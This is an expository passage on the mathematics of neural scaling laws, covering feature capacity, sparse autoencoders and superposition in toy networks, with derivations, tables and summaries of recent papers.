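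Brill assumes the links are random, because the way we encode an input has little to do with its meaning. Percolation theory, the mathematics of random clusters, then gives the sizes of the clusters that the links form. At a critical density of links, these sizes follow a power law. If the grid has six or more dimensions, the k-th largest cluster has a size proportional to k^(−2), so a = 2, and each cluster has an intrinsic dimension of 4. Sharma and Kaplan's manifold argument, which gives an exponent of 4 divided by the dimension, applies to each cluster, so g = 1.

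These values put a − 1 and g exactly at the boundary between the two cases, where the logarithm keeps the slope at about 0.85 instead of 1 even at a budget of a million units. Above the critical density, a single giant cluster dominates the data, and only the manifold argument applies. The quantization and manifold accounts are therefore limits of one model, with the exponent set by the frequencies in the quantization limit and by the geometry in the manifold limit.

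Brill tested the allocation rule on simulated clusters with a learner that predicts from the nearest known example. For this learner g is 0.5, so the large clusters should absorb the capacity. Among 2,000 random allocations of 500 units, the best ones were close to the predicted one. The loss also followed the predicted curve across 50 random seeds. This is a good check of the arithmetic, but it does not test whether neural networks find such allocations, because the program gave the learner each point's cluster and the formula fixed how many examples each cluster received.

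Comparing the prediction with language models depends on how capacity grows with the number of parameters. If capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, the predicted exponent is 1. If it is proportional to width, which in the Chinchilla models grew roughly as the parameter count to the power 0.387, the predicted exponent is 0.387. That is not far from the refitted value of 0.35, but Brill offers the conversion only as a conjecture.

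### Do autoencoders spend their capacity on common features?

The same problem arises for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to inspect networks. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary's entries are called *latents*, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to a feature. Reconstruction error falls roughly as a power law in the number of latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) adapts Brill's model to this case. The capacity c_i is now the number of latents that the autoencoder devotes to feature i, and N is the total number of latents.

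An autoencoder needs only one latent for a feature that is either present or absent, and extra latents would not help. If all features were like this, an autoencoder with N latents would find the N most common features. But some features are *feature manifolds*, which take a range of values along a curve or surface. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Two dimensions are enough to represent a circle, but training also penalises an autoencoder for activating latents, so it can lower its total loss by covering the circle with many latents that each respond to a short arc. In a test on a circle, adding latents kept reducing the loss until there were dozens of them.

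If g is smaller than a − 1 for such features, a bigger dictionary mostly cuts common manifolds into finer pieces. The number of features found grows only as N^((1+g)/a), so the number found per latent goes to zero. A single manifold can cause this. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath simulated a case with a = 1.5 in which the most common feature was a manifold with a small g and every other feature needed only one latent. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents went to the manifold. This would be a serious problem for finding rare features with bigger autoencoders.

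For convenience, the derivation assumes that each latent serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, which lets the losses add up. The subspaces can't all be perpendicular once there are more features than dimensions, so the model leaves out interference between features.

Which case applies to real autoencoders depends on a and g, and Michaud, Gorton and McGrath could not determine either. If features are the quanta of the earlier model, the scaling exponents of language models would suggest that a − 1 is between 0.07 and 0.34. Michaud et al. also suggest that a − 1 is about 0.5 to 0.7, based on the firing rates of latents, whose slopes against rank are 0.57 and 0.74. However, such a slope estimates a rather than a − 1.

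The value of g depended on the shape of the manifold. The researchers trained autoencoders on points from hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre. With six to eight dimensions, the loss fell with a g of only about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. That is below all the estimates of a − 1 above, so it would put autoencoders in the case where common features absorb the latents. But when the distance from the centre also varied, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, because the autoencoder had learned a set of axes with one latent for each direction along each axis. Real features probably vary in strength like this, and the researchers regard this result as the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause a problem in practice.

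If thousands of latents covered one small manifold, many of them would point in nearly the same direction. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath looked for such latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 language models. In some of these autoencoders, between 10 and 100 latents were almost parallel to their nearest neighbour. In the one they examined closely, which had about 262,000 latents, those neighbours never fired in more than 250 million tokens, so there was little sign of fine tiling. For an image model, a larger fraction of latents had close neighbours, but these could be duplicates. They left open whether real autoencoders use thousands of latents to tile a single manifold.

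Later work shows that real autoencoders use more latents for manifolds than a set of axes would need. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) trained five types of autoencoder on a layer of the language model Llama 3.1-8B. For known manifolds such as years, colours and temperatures, it added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained most of what remained. The explained share levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. Several partly redundant latents covered the same region, a pattern the paper calls *dilution*. On the manifold of years, most autoencoders had some latents for the last digit and others for the decade. These results do not show that manifolds' share of the latents grows with the dictionary, which the absorbing case requires.

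Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, studied the slope in 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two models. Its exponent varied widely between layers. About five sixths of the way through the network, it was within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that earlier work had measured at that depth in GPT-4. In the larger model, one measure of the activity's curvature explained 93% of the variation between layers. They conclude that curvature mostly acts by raising the loss floor, which flattens the measured slope because their fits had no constant for that floor. The correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that geometry, and hence g, sets the slope.

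They separated the effects of dimension and curvature by training autoencoders on 150 artificial manifolds. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the loss fell, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature mattered more for the error that remained at the largest dictionary size. The dependence on dimension fits Brill's formula for g. Each autoencoder was trained on only one manifold, so the experiment measures g but doesn't show how an autoencoder divides its latents among features of unequal frequency.

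### Capacity as a fraction of a dimension

So far capacity has been an abstract quantity that can go anywhere. For features stored as directions in a hidden space of width m, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, proposed a concrete measure. If W_i is the vector that represents feature i, its capacity is

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

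The sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator depends on the length of the feature's own vector, and the denominator adds its overlaps with the others. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1, so it has a dimension to itself. Two features that point in opposite directions along one line have a capacity of 1/2 each. Three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane have 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 each. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that capacity is the same quantity as the "feature dimensionality" that Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic defined in 2022.

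In each of these arrangements the capacities add up to the number of dimensions in use. In general they cannot add up to more than m. The overlaps of feature i with all n features form a vector with n entries, and C_i is the square of the i-th entry once this vector is scaled to length 1. Each overlap vector is a combination of the m rows of the weight matrix, so all of them lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions. No unit vector in that subspace can have an i-th entry larger than the length of the i-th coordinate unit vector's projection onto it, so C_i is at most the square of that length. Summed over all n features, these squared lengths equal the dimension of the subspace, which is at most m.

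The total capacity can also be smaller than the width m. Two features that share one direction in a plane have a capacity of 1/2 each, and one of the plane's two dimensions is unused. To use the whole width, a network has to divide its features into groups that are perpendicular to each other, with the vectors in each group spread evenly over the group's dimensions.

Dividing the m dimensions among features is again an allocation problem, but each feature's capacity must now be between 0 and 1. If extra capacity never raises the loss, the best solution uses the whole budget, and a little more capacity lowers the loss at the same rate λ for every feature that shares a dimension. A feature gets no capacity if the first bit would lower the loss at a rate below λ, and its own dimension if the last bit still lowers the loss at a rate above λ. This argument does not depend on the exact definition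 of capacity, as long as each allowed division can be achieved by some arrangement of vectors.

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ v_i x_i², with too few neurons. The weight v_i is the importance of feature i. The features are independent and have the same distribution, whose kurtosis k measures how much of the variation comes from rare, large values. It is 3 for a bell curve. A feature that is usually zero has a kurtosis inversely proportional to how often it is present, so sparse features have a high k. The marginal benefit of capacity depends only on the feature's own vector length and capacity, and for k above 3 the solution is

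C_i = (k−1)/(k−3) · v_i/λ − 2/(k−3), limited to the range from 0 to 1

(λ is here rescaled so that a feature gets its own dimension when v_i reaches λ.)

With four features of importance 10, 3, 3 and 1, two dimensions, and k = 5, the formula becomes C_i = 2v_i/λ − 1, and the capacities add up to 2 when λ = 4. The most important feature gets its own dimension, the next two share the other one equally, and the last gets nothing. The marginal benefits are 200, 32, 32 and 8, so any reallocation of capacity would raise the loss.

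Features share dimensions only if their importance lies between 2λ/(k−1) and λ. At k = 5, the top of this range is twice the bottom. A feature that is present in 1% of inputs, with values spread evenly around zero, has a kurtosis k of 180, which makes the top about 90 times the bottom. The range disappears at k = 3. Below that, returns to capacity increase, and the best solution gives one dimension to each of the m most important features and none to the rest. Trained networks with six features and three neurons showed the same pattern, with features jumping suddenly from ignored to fully stored when they were common and changing gradually when they were rare. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) also found that more frequent features take up more space in a trained toy model.

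No feature can take more than one dimension, so a network of width m that uses its whole capacity must store at least m features. Common features therefore cannot keep absorbing capacity as the network grows unless they are more complicated than a single direction, as manifolds are.

When features are stored as overlapping directions, the loss depends not only on capacity in this sense but also on how often the features occur together and how the network reads them out. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two on-off features that point in opposite directions along one line. Each has a capacity of 1/2, and a linear readout recovers at most half of its variance, however rare the features are. A readout that sets negative values to zero makes an error only when both features are present. If each is present in 1% of inputs, this readout recovers about 99% of the variance with the same vectors.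 So C_i cannot simply replace c_i in the formula c_i^(−g).

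## Why does the loss fall as one over width when features overlap?

Features that share dimensions interfere with each other, so one active feature causes an error when another is read. Liu and colleagues studied this in small trained networks of width m. When a network stored every feature, its loss fell roughly as 1/m for several quite different distributions of feature frequency. When it stored only about m features and dropped the rest, the shape of the loss curve depended on the feature frequencies.

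### One matrix that stores and reads

They adapted a model that Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022) had introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network has to compress a sparse list x of n feature values, each between 0 and 2 when present, into m numbers and then reconstruct it. A single matrix W has one row W_i of m numbers for each feature, and the network uses it twice:

h = Wᵀx

y = ReLU(Wh + b)

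The first step sums the vectors of the active features, each multiplied by its value, to get a hidden vector h with m entries. The second step takes the dot product of h with each feature's vector and adds a bias b_i. A ReLU then sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts only W and b to reduce the squared error of y, summed over all features and averaged over inputs.

Three features fit into two dimensions without error as long as they appear one at a time. Suppose their directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane and the biases are zero. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is the input. If the first two are both active with value 1, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the output is 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the squared error is 1/2.

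With more features, some overlaps are positive, and the ReLU alone cannot remove the interference they cause. A negative bias can, because it pushes small positive readings below zero. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* with 50 features in 25 dimensions, where every pair of vectors has an overlap of either 1/7 or −1/7. They set six of the features to 1. The dot products for those six are all above 6/7 and the other 44 are lower, so a bias of −6/7 leaves only those six outputs positive. The bias also makes the six readings too small, so the network has to compensate by lengthening the vectors. The remaining error comes mostly from this trade-off.

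### Controlling the degree of superposition

To compare networks that drop features with networks that store them all, Liu and colleagues needed a way to produce either kind on demand. They used *weight decay*, a standard training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A feature then keeps its vector only if the loss pushes back hard enough. They also ran it in reverse. With learning rate η and decay strength γ, each step adds one of these changes to the ordinary update:

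W_i ← W_i − ηγ W_i, if γ ≥ 0

W_i ← W_i + η|γ| W_i (1/‖W_i‖ − 1), if γ < 0

The second rule lengthens vectors shorter than 1 and shortens those longer than 1, so every feature, however rare, ends up with a vector of length near 1.

In the trained networks, the lengths of the feature vectors clustered near 0 or near 1, so Liu and colleagues counted a feature as stored if its vector was longer than 1/2. Under strong positive weight decay, about m of the n features were stored, which is called *weak superposition*. Under negative weight decay, nearly all of them were, which is called *strong superposition*. This count does not determine which arrangement has the lower loss on given data, because the loss also depends on how sparse the data are.

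### Weak superposition and the missing tail

Suppose that a network stores the K most common features without any overlap and gives the others no vector. The stored features cause no error. For a dropped feature, the best the network can do is to output a constant, and the best constant is the feature's average value. The squared error is then the variance of x_i. The values average 1 when the feature is present, and their squares average 4/3, so this variance is (4/3)p_i − p_i². For rare features the second term is negligible, which leaves

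L ≈ (4/3) · Σ_(i>K) p_i

This is the same tail sum as in the quantization model, with dimensions in place of skills. If K = m and p_i is proportional to i^(−a) with a above 1, the loss falls as m^(−(a−1)), provided n is much larger than m. Other frequency distributions give other curves. The table covers three distributions that Liu and colleagues used. It shows the share of all feature occurrences that a network misses if there are 10,240 features and it stores one per dimension.

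| Width m | Exponential, p_i ∝ e^(−i/400) | Power law, a = 1.2 | Linear, p_i ∝ n − i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.81 |

On logarithmic axes, the exponential curve bends sharply downwards, the linear curve is almost flat, and only the power-law curve is close to a straight line. Its slopes between rows are 0.34 and 0.45 instead of a − 1 = 0.2, because the list ends at 10,240 features, which cuts off the tail.

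Liu and colleagues tested the tail formula in networks with 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100. Given the number of features each network actually stored, the formula closely matched the measured losses for all positive values of γ. The prediction that α_m = a − 1 also requires the network to store exactly the m most common features, so they checked it in the nine settings closest to this ideal, all with a above 1. The measured exponents were near a − 1. Weight decay of about 0.5 worked best. Stronger decay erased features the network had room for, and in some cases a wider network stored no more features than a narrower one.

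### How small can the overlaps be?

In strong superposition every feature is represented, so the loss must come from overlaps between feature vectors. No arrangement of the vectors can reduce the overlap below a certain minimum, which we can derive in a few lines.

Take n vectors w_1, …, w_n of length 1 in m dimensions, with n greater than m, and form the m-by-m matrix S = Σ w_i w_iᵀ. The sum of the squared overlaps (w_i · w_j)² over all pairs, including each vector with itself, equals the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues of S. The m eigenvalues add up to n, because every vector contributes its squared length of 1. For a fixed total, a sum of squares is smallest when all the terms are equal. Each eigenvalue is then n/m, and the sum of squares is n²/m. Removing the n overlaps of vectors with themselves and dividing by the n(n−1) remaining pairs gives

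mean squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

The largest squared overlap is at least the mean, so some pair must overlap by at least κ, the square root of this expression. This lower bound is called the *Welch bound*. When n is much larger than m, κ² is close to 1/m.

An arrangement reaches the minimum for the mean when the eigenvalues are all equal, so that the vectors cover all directions evenly. Such an arrangement is called a *tight frame*. The largest overlap equals κ only if all pairs also overlap by the same amount apart from sign, which makes the arrangement an *equiangular tight frame*. The simplest example is the three vectors at 120 degrees. With n = 3 and m = 2, the formula gives a squared overlap of 1/4, which matches the overlap of −1/2 between each pair.

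Random unit vectors come close to the minimum mean squared overlap without any optimization. If we point the first coordinate axis along one random vector, its overlap with a second is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of the second vector's m coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so the expected squared overlap is exactly 1/m. The following table compares this value with the minimum for 10,240 features.

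| Width m | Random vectors, 1/m | Minimum mean squared overlap, κ² | Smallest possible largest overlap, κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0156 | 0.0155 | 0.125 |
| 256 | 0.0039 | 0.0038 | 0.062 |
| 1,024 | 0.00098 | 0.00088 | 0.030 |
| 5,120 | 0.00020 | 0.00010 | 0.010 |

Increasing the width from 256 to 1,024 divides the minimum by 4.3, compared with 4 for random vectors. The gap becomes large only when the width is a large fraction of the number of features.

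### From overlaps to the loss

The simplest argument for a loss that scales as 1/m, which Liu and colleagues use, starts from an input with a single active feature j. The network's reading of feature i is then proportional to W_i · W_j, so its squared error is proportional to the squared overlap, which scales as 1/m. This argument omits that feature j interferes with every other feature, not just one. With 10,240 features and a width of 1,024, the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to at least 9. Without a ReLU to filter out this interference, an active feature with value 1 would cause a squared error of at least 9, while dropping the feature would cause an error of only 1, so superposition does not help.

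The argument works with the ReLU and the right bias. Suppose that the vectors form an equiangular tight frame, every input has exactly one active feature, and its value v is between 0 and 2. The interference on any other feature is at most 2κ, so a bias of −2κ removes all of it. The only remaining error is that the active feature's output is too low by 2κ, so the loss is about 4κ². Making the vectors slightly longer raises this output, and with a squared length of 1 + 1.5κ the average squared error falls to about κ². For 10,240 features this is 0.0038 at width 256 and 0.00088 at width 1,024, the same numbers as in the table. This calculation does not use the feature frequencies.

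Real inputs can have several active features, whose interference adds up. In the experiments, inputs had one active feature on average. When all features are equally common, this means about 37% of inputs have no active feature, 37% have one and 26% have two or more. Guo and colleagues treat the total interference on a feature as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, and assume it has the smallest variance that the formula for the mean allows. They then express the bias as a multiple of the noise's standard deviation. The best multiple depends on how sparse the features are but not on the width. As the width m grows, the standard deviation, the bias and the error in the readings therefore all fall as 1/√m, so the squared error falls as 1/m.

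Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, found the same scaling for equally common features in a version of the model with separate matrices for storing and reading. The product of the two matrices shows how strongly each input affects each output. In a trained network with 512 features, each present 4.5% of the time, every feature affected its own output with nearly the same strength, 1.29 ± 0.01, and the biases were close to −0.18. The effects on other outputs looked like random noise. These regularities became more exact in larger networks, where the loss depended only on the shared strength, the shared bias and the size of the noise.

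Cowsik and colleagues proved a lower bound on the noise that closely resembles the Welch bound. They then used a Hadamard matrix, a regular pattern of plus and minus ones, to construct weights that reach this bound, and optimized the other two numbers. These constructed weights had essentially the same loss as the trained ones. When features are rare enough, the loss per feature is proportional to p²n/m, up to logarithmic factors, so it falls as 1/m for a fixed set of features. They also proved that replacing the ReLU with any other function applied to each output separately could improve the loss by at most logarithmic factors, so the exponent is not specific to the ReLU. These results assume the regularities that they observed in training, and they did not prove that the best solution must have them.

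### Exponents in trained networks

Liu and colleagues trained networks with 10,240 features at eight widths from 8 to 1,024, using the three frequency distributions in the first table. They generated new inputs at every step, so the amount of data was not a limit, and training four times as long did not change the final loss. With negative weight decay, the exponents α_m were:

- 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponential frequencies
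- 1.0 ± 0.1 for power-law frequencies with a = 1.2
- 0.89 ± 0.05 for linearly decreasing frequencies

These losses were also much lower than those of the networks in weak superposition. The regimes differ most clearly for the linear distribution, where the tail formula gives an almost flat curve. However, the fitted exponent there is 0.89, about two standard errors below 1. The Welch bound does not explain why the exponent is below 1, because the minimum overlap falls slightly faster than 1/m. The fits for the power-law and linear distributions left out the two narrowest networks. Overlaps are large at small widths (κ is about 0.18 at width 32), and the argument that everything shrinks in proportion probably holds less well there.

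They then varied the steepness of the power law in networks with 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100. They tried 17 values of a between 0 and 2. The exponent stayed near 1 until a reached about 1.5 and then rose. The results roughly followed the rule

α_m ≈ max(1, 2(a − 1))

For a = 1.2, the rule gives an exponent of 1, where weak superposition would give 0.2 for a long list of features. For a = 2, it gives 2, where weak superposition would give 1. Nobody has derived this rule. Liu and colleagues write that they could not solve for the best W in the strong superposition regime and cannot predict exactly where the exponent starts to rise.

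### Steep frequencies

The 1/m law should break when feature frequencies fall off very steeply. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues consider the extreme case in which only the first feature ever occurs. The network can give that feature its own direction, so the loss is zero at any width. With less extreme data, a network can still lower its loss by giving common features more room and squeezing rare ones together. The argument for 1/m assumes that the vectors cover all directions evenly, which is then no longer true.

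The value 2(a − 1) comes from a limit on how many vectors can be equiangular, meaning that all their overlaps have the same size. In m dimensions there can be at most m(m+1)/2, or about m²/2, because the matrices w_i w_iᵀ formed from such vectors are linearly independent and the space of symmetric m-by-m matrices has only m(m+1)/2 dimensions. A similar limit seemed to hold in the trained networks. Vector lengths formed two groups, one just above 1 and one just below, and the longer vectors belonged to the more common features. There were around m²/2 longer vectors, or n if n was smaller, and their mean squared overlap was close to 1/m. When frequencies were fairly even, their overlaps also varied much less in size than those of random vectors. But many of the rarer features had large overlaps that hardly shrank as the network grew.

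Liu and colleagues therefore divide the features into about m²/2 that the network represents well and a remainder that it represents badly. If the badly represented features cause a fixed error each time they occur, their share of the loss is the tail of the frequency distribution beyond rank m²/2:

Σ_(i>m²/2) p_i ∝ (m²/2)^(−(a−1)) ∝ m^(−2(a−1))

The exponent is twice that of weak superposition because the number of well-represented features grows as the square of the width.

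This argument does not explain why the measured α_m is the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1). If one part of the loss fell as 1/m and the other as m^(−2(a−1)), the total would eventually follow the slower of the two, and α_m would be the smaller exponent. When a = 1.2, for example, the rare features should slow the decline to an exponent of 0.4, but the measured exponent is about 1. The error from rare features must therefore also shrink with width when frequencies are fairly even, and the error from common features must shrink faster than 1/m when frequencies fall steeply. Liu and colleagues suggest that as a increases, training concentrates on the most common features, so the rare ones account for most of the remaining loss. They call the division into two groups oversimplified and think that features probably get gradually less room as their frequency falls.

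The calculation for a single active feature suggests a better reason why the exponent should not fall below 1. A network can always treat all its features alike, and its loss then falls as 1/m whatever their frequencies. When the frequencies fall steeply, the network may be able to do better, but it never has to do worse. This argument supports only the first half of the rule, and does not show that the exponent for steep data should be 2(a − 1).

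Liu and colleagues also tested widths at which m²/2 exceeds the number of features, leaving room for every feature to be well represented. With 1,000 features, this requires a width above about 45. The original range of 10 to 100 included widths on both sides of that threshold, while the new range of 50 to 150 was entirely above it. On the two-group account, the 1/m law should then hold for steep data as well. The exponent stayed near 1 for a below 1.5. For steeper data it still rose above 1, but stayed below 2(a − 1). The steep half of the rule therefore seems to depend partly on the range of widths, and may be more specific to those networks than a general law would be.

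### How much of this depends on optimization?

The derivations in the preceding sections all rely on a network finding the best use of a limited capacity, but the exponent here depends on much weaker conditions. For 10,240 features, random directions have a mean squared overlap only 2.5% above the smallest possible value at width 256, and about 11% above it at width 1,024. Training can lower the average only to that minimum, so it has little room to change how the average falls with width. As long as the vectors point in all directions about equally and the number of features n is much larger than the width m, the 1/m scaling follows from the geometry of the space.

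Optimization matters more for the largest overlaps. Among 10,240 random vectors in 256 dimensions, the worst pair overlaps by about a third, compared with the Welch bound of 0.062. A network with random directions therefore needs a larger bias to filter out the same share of the interference, so its loss is higher. Results from Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an idea of how much this matters. They study how many features, each either 0 or 1, can be active at once if the network must identify every combination correctly. For an equiangular tight frame the number grows as √m, and their exact formula would allow 17 active features with n = 10,240 and m = 1,024. For random vectors they prove that a number of order √(m/log n) can be active. The guarantee for random vectors is thus weaker by a factor that depends on the number of features but not on the width, and such a factor changes the height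 of the loss curve without changing its slope.

The weights Cowsik and colleagues constructed suggest that equal angles are not essential either. The weight vectors form a tight frame, but their overlaps differ from pair to pair, and the loss still matched that of trained networks. With many active features, the interference on each output is a sum of many small contributions, and only its total variance matters much.

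The argument applies only if the network learns to keep a vector of about the right length for every feature and to set the biases to match the interference. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, negative weight decay kept the vectors at about the right length. Without these conditions, the same geometry would give a high loss, as the example above shows with its total interference of 9.

When features occur with unequal frequencies, optimization can reduce the loss further, because the loss weights each feature's error by how often the feature occurs, while the minimum on overlaps applies to the unweighted average. Guo and colleagues' formula, which treats all stored features alike, predicted no change in the loss when they made frequencies less even at a fixed average, but in trained networks the loss fell. They explained the difference with a measure of how many dimensions each feature occupies.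 These shares add up to m, and a feature's total squared overlap with the others is roughly one divided by its share. A feature with twice the share therefore receives half as much interference, and they calculated that common features should get larger shares than rare ones. Their calculation is accurate only for slightly uneven frequencies, so it explains why the loss falls but does not give the exponent for steep power laws.

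The 1/m law is compatible with the fact that the number of nearly perpendicular vectors that fit into m dimensions grows exponentially with m. As Liu and colleagues explain in their slides, the exponential count is the number of vectors that fit when overlaps must stay within a fixed tolerance, such as 0.1. The scaling law instead describes how the average overlap shrinks as the width grows and the number of features stays fixed. A network may therefore have room for an enormous number of features at a given tolerance and still need to double its width to halve its loss.

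An exponent of 1 can also arise without overlap between features. If many neurons compute the same quantity, each with independent noise, the squared error of their average falls as one over the number of neurons. Liu and colleagues point out that this applies when a network has more neurons than it needs, whereas their model concerns networks with far more features than dimensions. Measuring the exponent therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations, but the overlap account also predicts that the squared overlaps between feature vectors should shrink as 1/m.

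## When does the best solution keep every feature, and when does it drop some?

In the previous section's experiments, weight decay determined whether a network dropped its rare features or stored them all. Guo and colleagues trained the same kind of network on squared error alone, without weight decay. In their main experiments, 10,000 features all had the same probability p = E/n of being present, where E is the average number of active features per input. Wide networks stored every feature. Narrow networks stored some and shrank the vectors of the others almost to zero, although the features were statistically identical. The loss fell as 1/m only in the wide networks, so the 1/m law begins at about the width where networks start storing every feature.

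### Why storing only m features is not best

Suppose a network stores m features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest. It can lower its loss by storing one more feature in the direction opposite one of the first m. As in the earlier example of two opposite features, both outputs are right unless both features are present. When both are present, the network stores only the difference between their values, so the output for the larger one is too low by the smaller value, and the output for the smaller one is zero. The total squared error is twice the square of the smaller value, and this error averages 4/3 when the values are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

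If the features are independent, both are present in a fraction p² of inputs, so storing the extra feature adds (4/3)p² to the loss. Dropping it adds (4/3)p − p², so storing it is better whenever p is below 4/7. With E = 50 and n = 10,000, p is 0.005, and storing the feature avoids about 200 times as much loss as it adds. In general, the loss avoided is of order E/n and the loss added is of order (E/n)². Independence matters because pairing two features that always occurred together would add about as much loss as it avoids.

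Networks that store exactly m features thus do so because of weight decay. In the networks that Guo and colleagues trained, the number of stored features always exceeded the width m. The pairing argument does not determine how many features to store, though. Only 2m features can be stored in opposite pairs, and any further feature has to overlap with several others.

### How many features are worth storing?

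To find the best number of features to store, Guo and colleagues assume that r features have vectors of equal length and equal biases, and that the other n − r have no vector. They apply the noise calculation from the previous section only to the r stored features, then choose the vector length, the bias and r to minimise the loss.

On average, pr of the stored features are active. Each adds noise with a variance of 4/3 (the mean square of its value) times 1/m (the mean squared overlap when r is much larger than m), so the noise on every reading has variance

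σ² ≈ (4/3) · pr/m

When a feature is absent, its output should be zero, so the bias has to cancel most of this noise. There are about 1/p inactive features for every active one, so the noise must very rarely exceed the magnitude of the bias. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the best bias is about −σ√(2 ln(1/p)).

Longer vectors make up for only part of what the bias takes from the features that are present, because the bias subtracts the same amount from every reading while a longer vector multiplies it. With values between 0 and 2, the best length leaves an error of one quarter of the squared bias. An active stored feature therefore has an expected squared error of about

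(1/4) · 2 ln(1/p) · σ² = (2/3) · (pr/m) · ln(1/p)

An active feature that the network has dropped has an error of about 4/3. Adding up both kinds gives the total loss:

L(r) ≈ (2/3) · (p²r²/m) · ln(1/p) + (4/3) · p(n − r)

The first term grows as the square of r, since each extra stored feature has an error of its own and also adds noise to all the others. Dropping a feature always costs the same. The loss is lowest at

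r = m / (p ln(1/p))

or at r = n if this number is larger than n. The two are equal at the *critical width*

m* = np ln(1/p) = E ln(n/E)

Below the width m*, the best network drops some features (a *partial representation*), and above it the best network keeps them all (a *full representation*). A simpler calculation, which finds the width at which a stored feature has the same error as a dropped one, gives half of m* because it leaves out the noise that the last feature adds to the others.

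For 10,000 features with E = 50, the formula gives a critical width of about 265, while the trained networks stored every feature at widths of about 350 and above. For E = 1, the formula gives about 9, far below the width of any practical language model.

These numbers are rough because the derivation requires the noise to be small and E to be much larger than 1. At a width of 265, the noise in the first example has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the formula's bias is −1.6, which is larger in magnitude than the average value of an active feature. The formula also wrongly implies that the critical width shrinks when feature values vary less. In trained networks it grew, as it does in a numerical solution of the same theory without the small-noise approximation. The dependence on E is more reliable. When Guo and colleagues divided the width by E ln(n/E), the transitions for different values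 of E lined up, so the unknown factor in front seems to be a constant of order one.

This also helps interpret the large experiments by Liu and colleagues, which had 10,240 features, E = 1 and widths from 8 to 1,024. If the features had been equally common, almost all of these widths would have been above the critical width, and negative weight decay would have pushed the networks towards the solution that the loss itself favours.

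### The loss on each side of the transition

Substituting the best r into L(r) gives a loss of (4/3)E · (1 − m/(2m*)) below the critical width and (2/3)E · m*/m above it. The table lists these losses as fractions of the loss from dropping every feature.

| Width relative to m* | Share of features stored | Loss | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
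| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.05 | 1 |

The trained networks' loss had the same kind of bend, falling slowly with width up to the transition and roughly as 1/m after it. Fitting a single power law to widths on both sides of the transition would therefore give an exponent between 0 and 1 that is an artifact of the widths chosen.

Two restricted versions of the network show that little of this depends on fine-tuning the directions. In one, the directions stay random, and training adjusts only one length and one bias shared by all features. Its loss curve had the same trend and a similar bend. In the other, training can change the directions, but all vectors must have equal length. Above the critical width, its loss was very close to that of the unrestricted network. Its mean squared overlap reached the Welch minimum, so further improvement could come only from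 the shape of the noise distribution. Training made large positive interference rarer than in a bell curve, which helps because only positive interference can get past the bias.

The symmetric solution by Cowsik and colleagues, in which the network treats all features alike, has a similar transition. They call this solution the Persian rug, after the pattern its weights form when plotted as an image. When m/n is far below p, the loss per feature is about the same as if the network had dropped every feature. When m/n is far above p, the 1/m law applies. The transition happens around m = E, which is the critical width without its logarithm.

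Below the transition, however, the network can do better by storing only some features. Treating them all alike makes every reading so noisy that the network can recover little about any feature. If it stores only half of them, the first term of L(r) falls to a quarter of its value, because half as many features are stored and each receives half as much noise. Cowsik and colleagues showed that their weights were the best among symmetric ones, and the partial representations in narrow networks lack this symmetry.

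### Unequal frequencies and crowded inputs

When Guo and colleagues made the frequencies follow a power law, p_i ∝ i^(−a), narrow networks mostly stored the common features, and wider ones added rarer features roughly in order of frequency. The critical width rose with a. One likely reason is that a rare feature is absent from more inputs, so its bias must filter the noise more strictly, which makes its reading less accurate when it is present. The loss still fell as a increased, as the previous section explained.

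At a = 0.2, the most common of 10,000 features occurs about five times as often as the average one. The theory correctly predicted that common features would have shorter vectors and less negative biases, but it overestimated both effects. In the networks of Liu and colleagues, however, common features had longer vectors. The two studies differ in weight decay, width and E, and it is unclear which of these explains the opposite result.

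The clean division into stored and dropped features also disappears when frequencies fall steeply. With E = 1 and a = 2, vector lengths changed smoothly from common to rare features even in narrow networks, so there was no identifiable critical width. The transition remained clear up to about a = 1, the exponent in Zipf's law. Frequencies cannot fall steeply when many features are active at once. With 10,000 features and E = 50, a must be below 0.70, or the most common feature would need a probability above 1.

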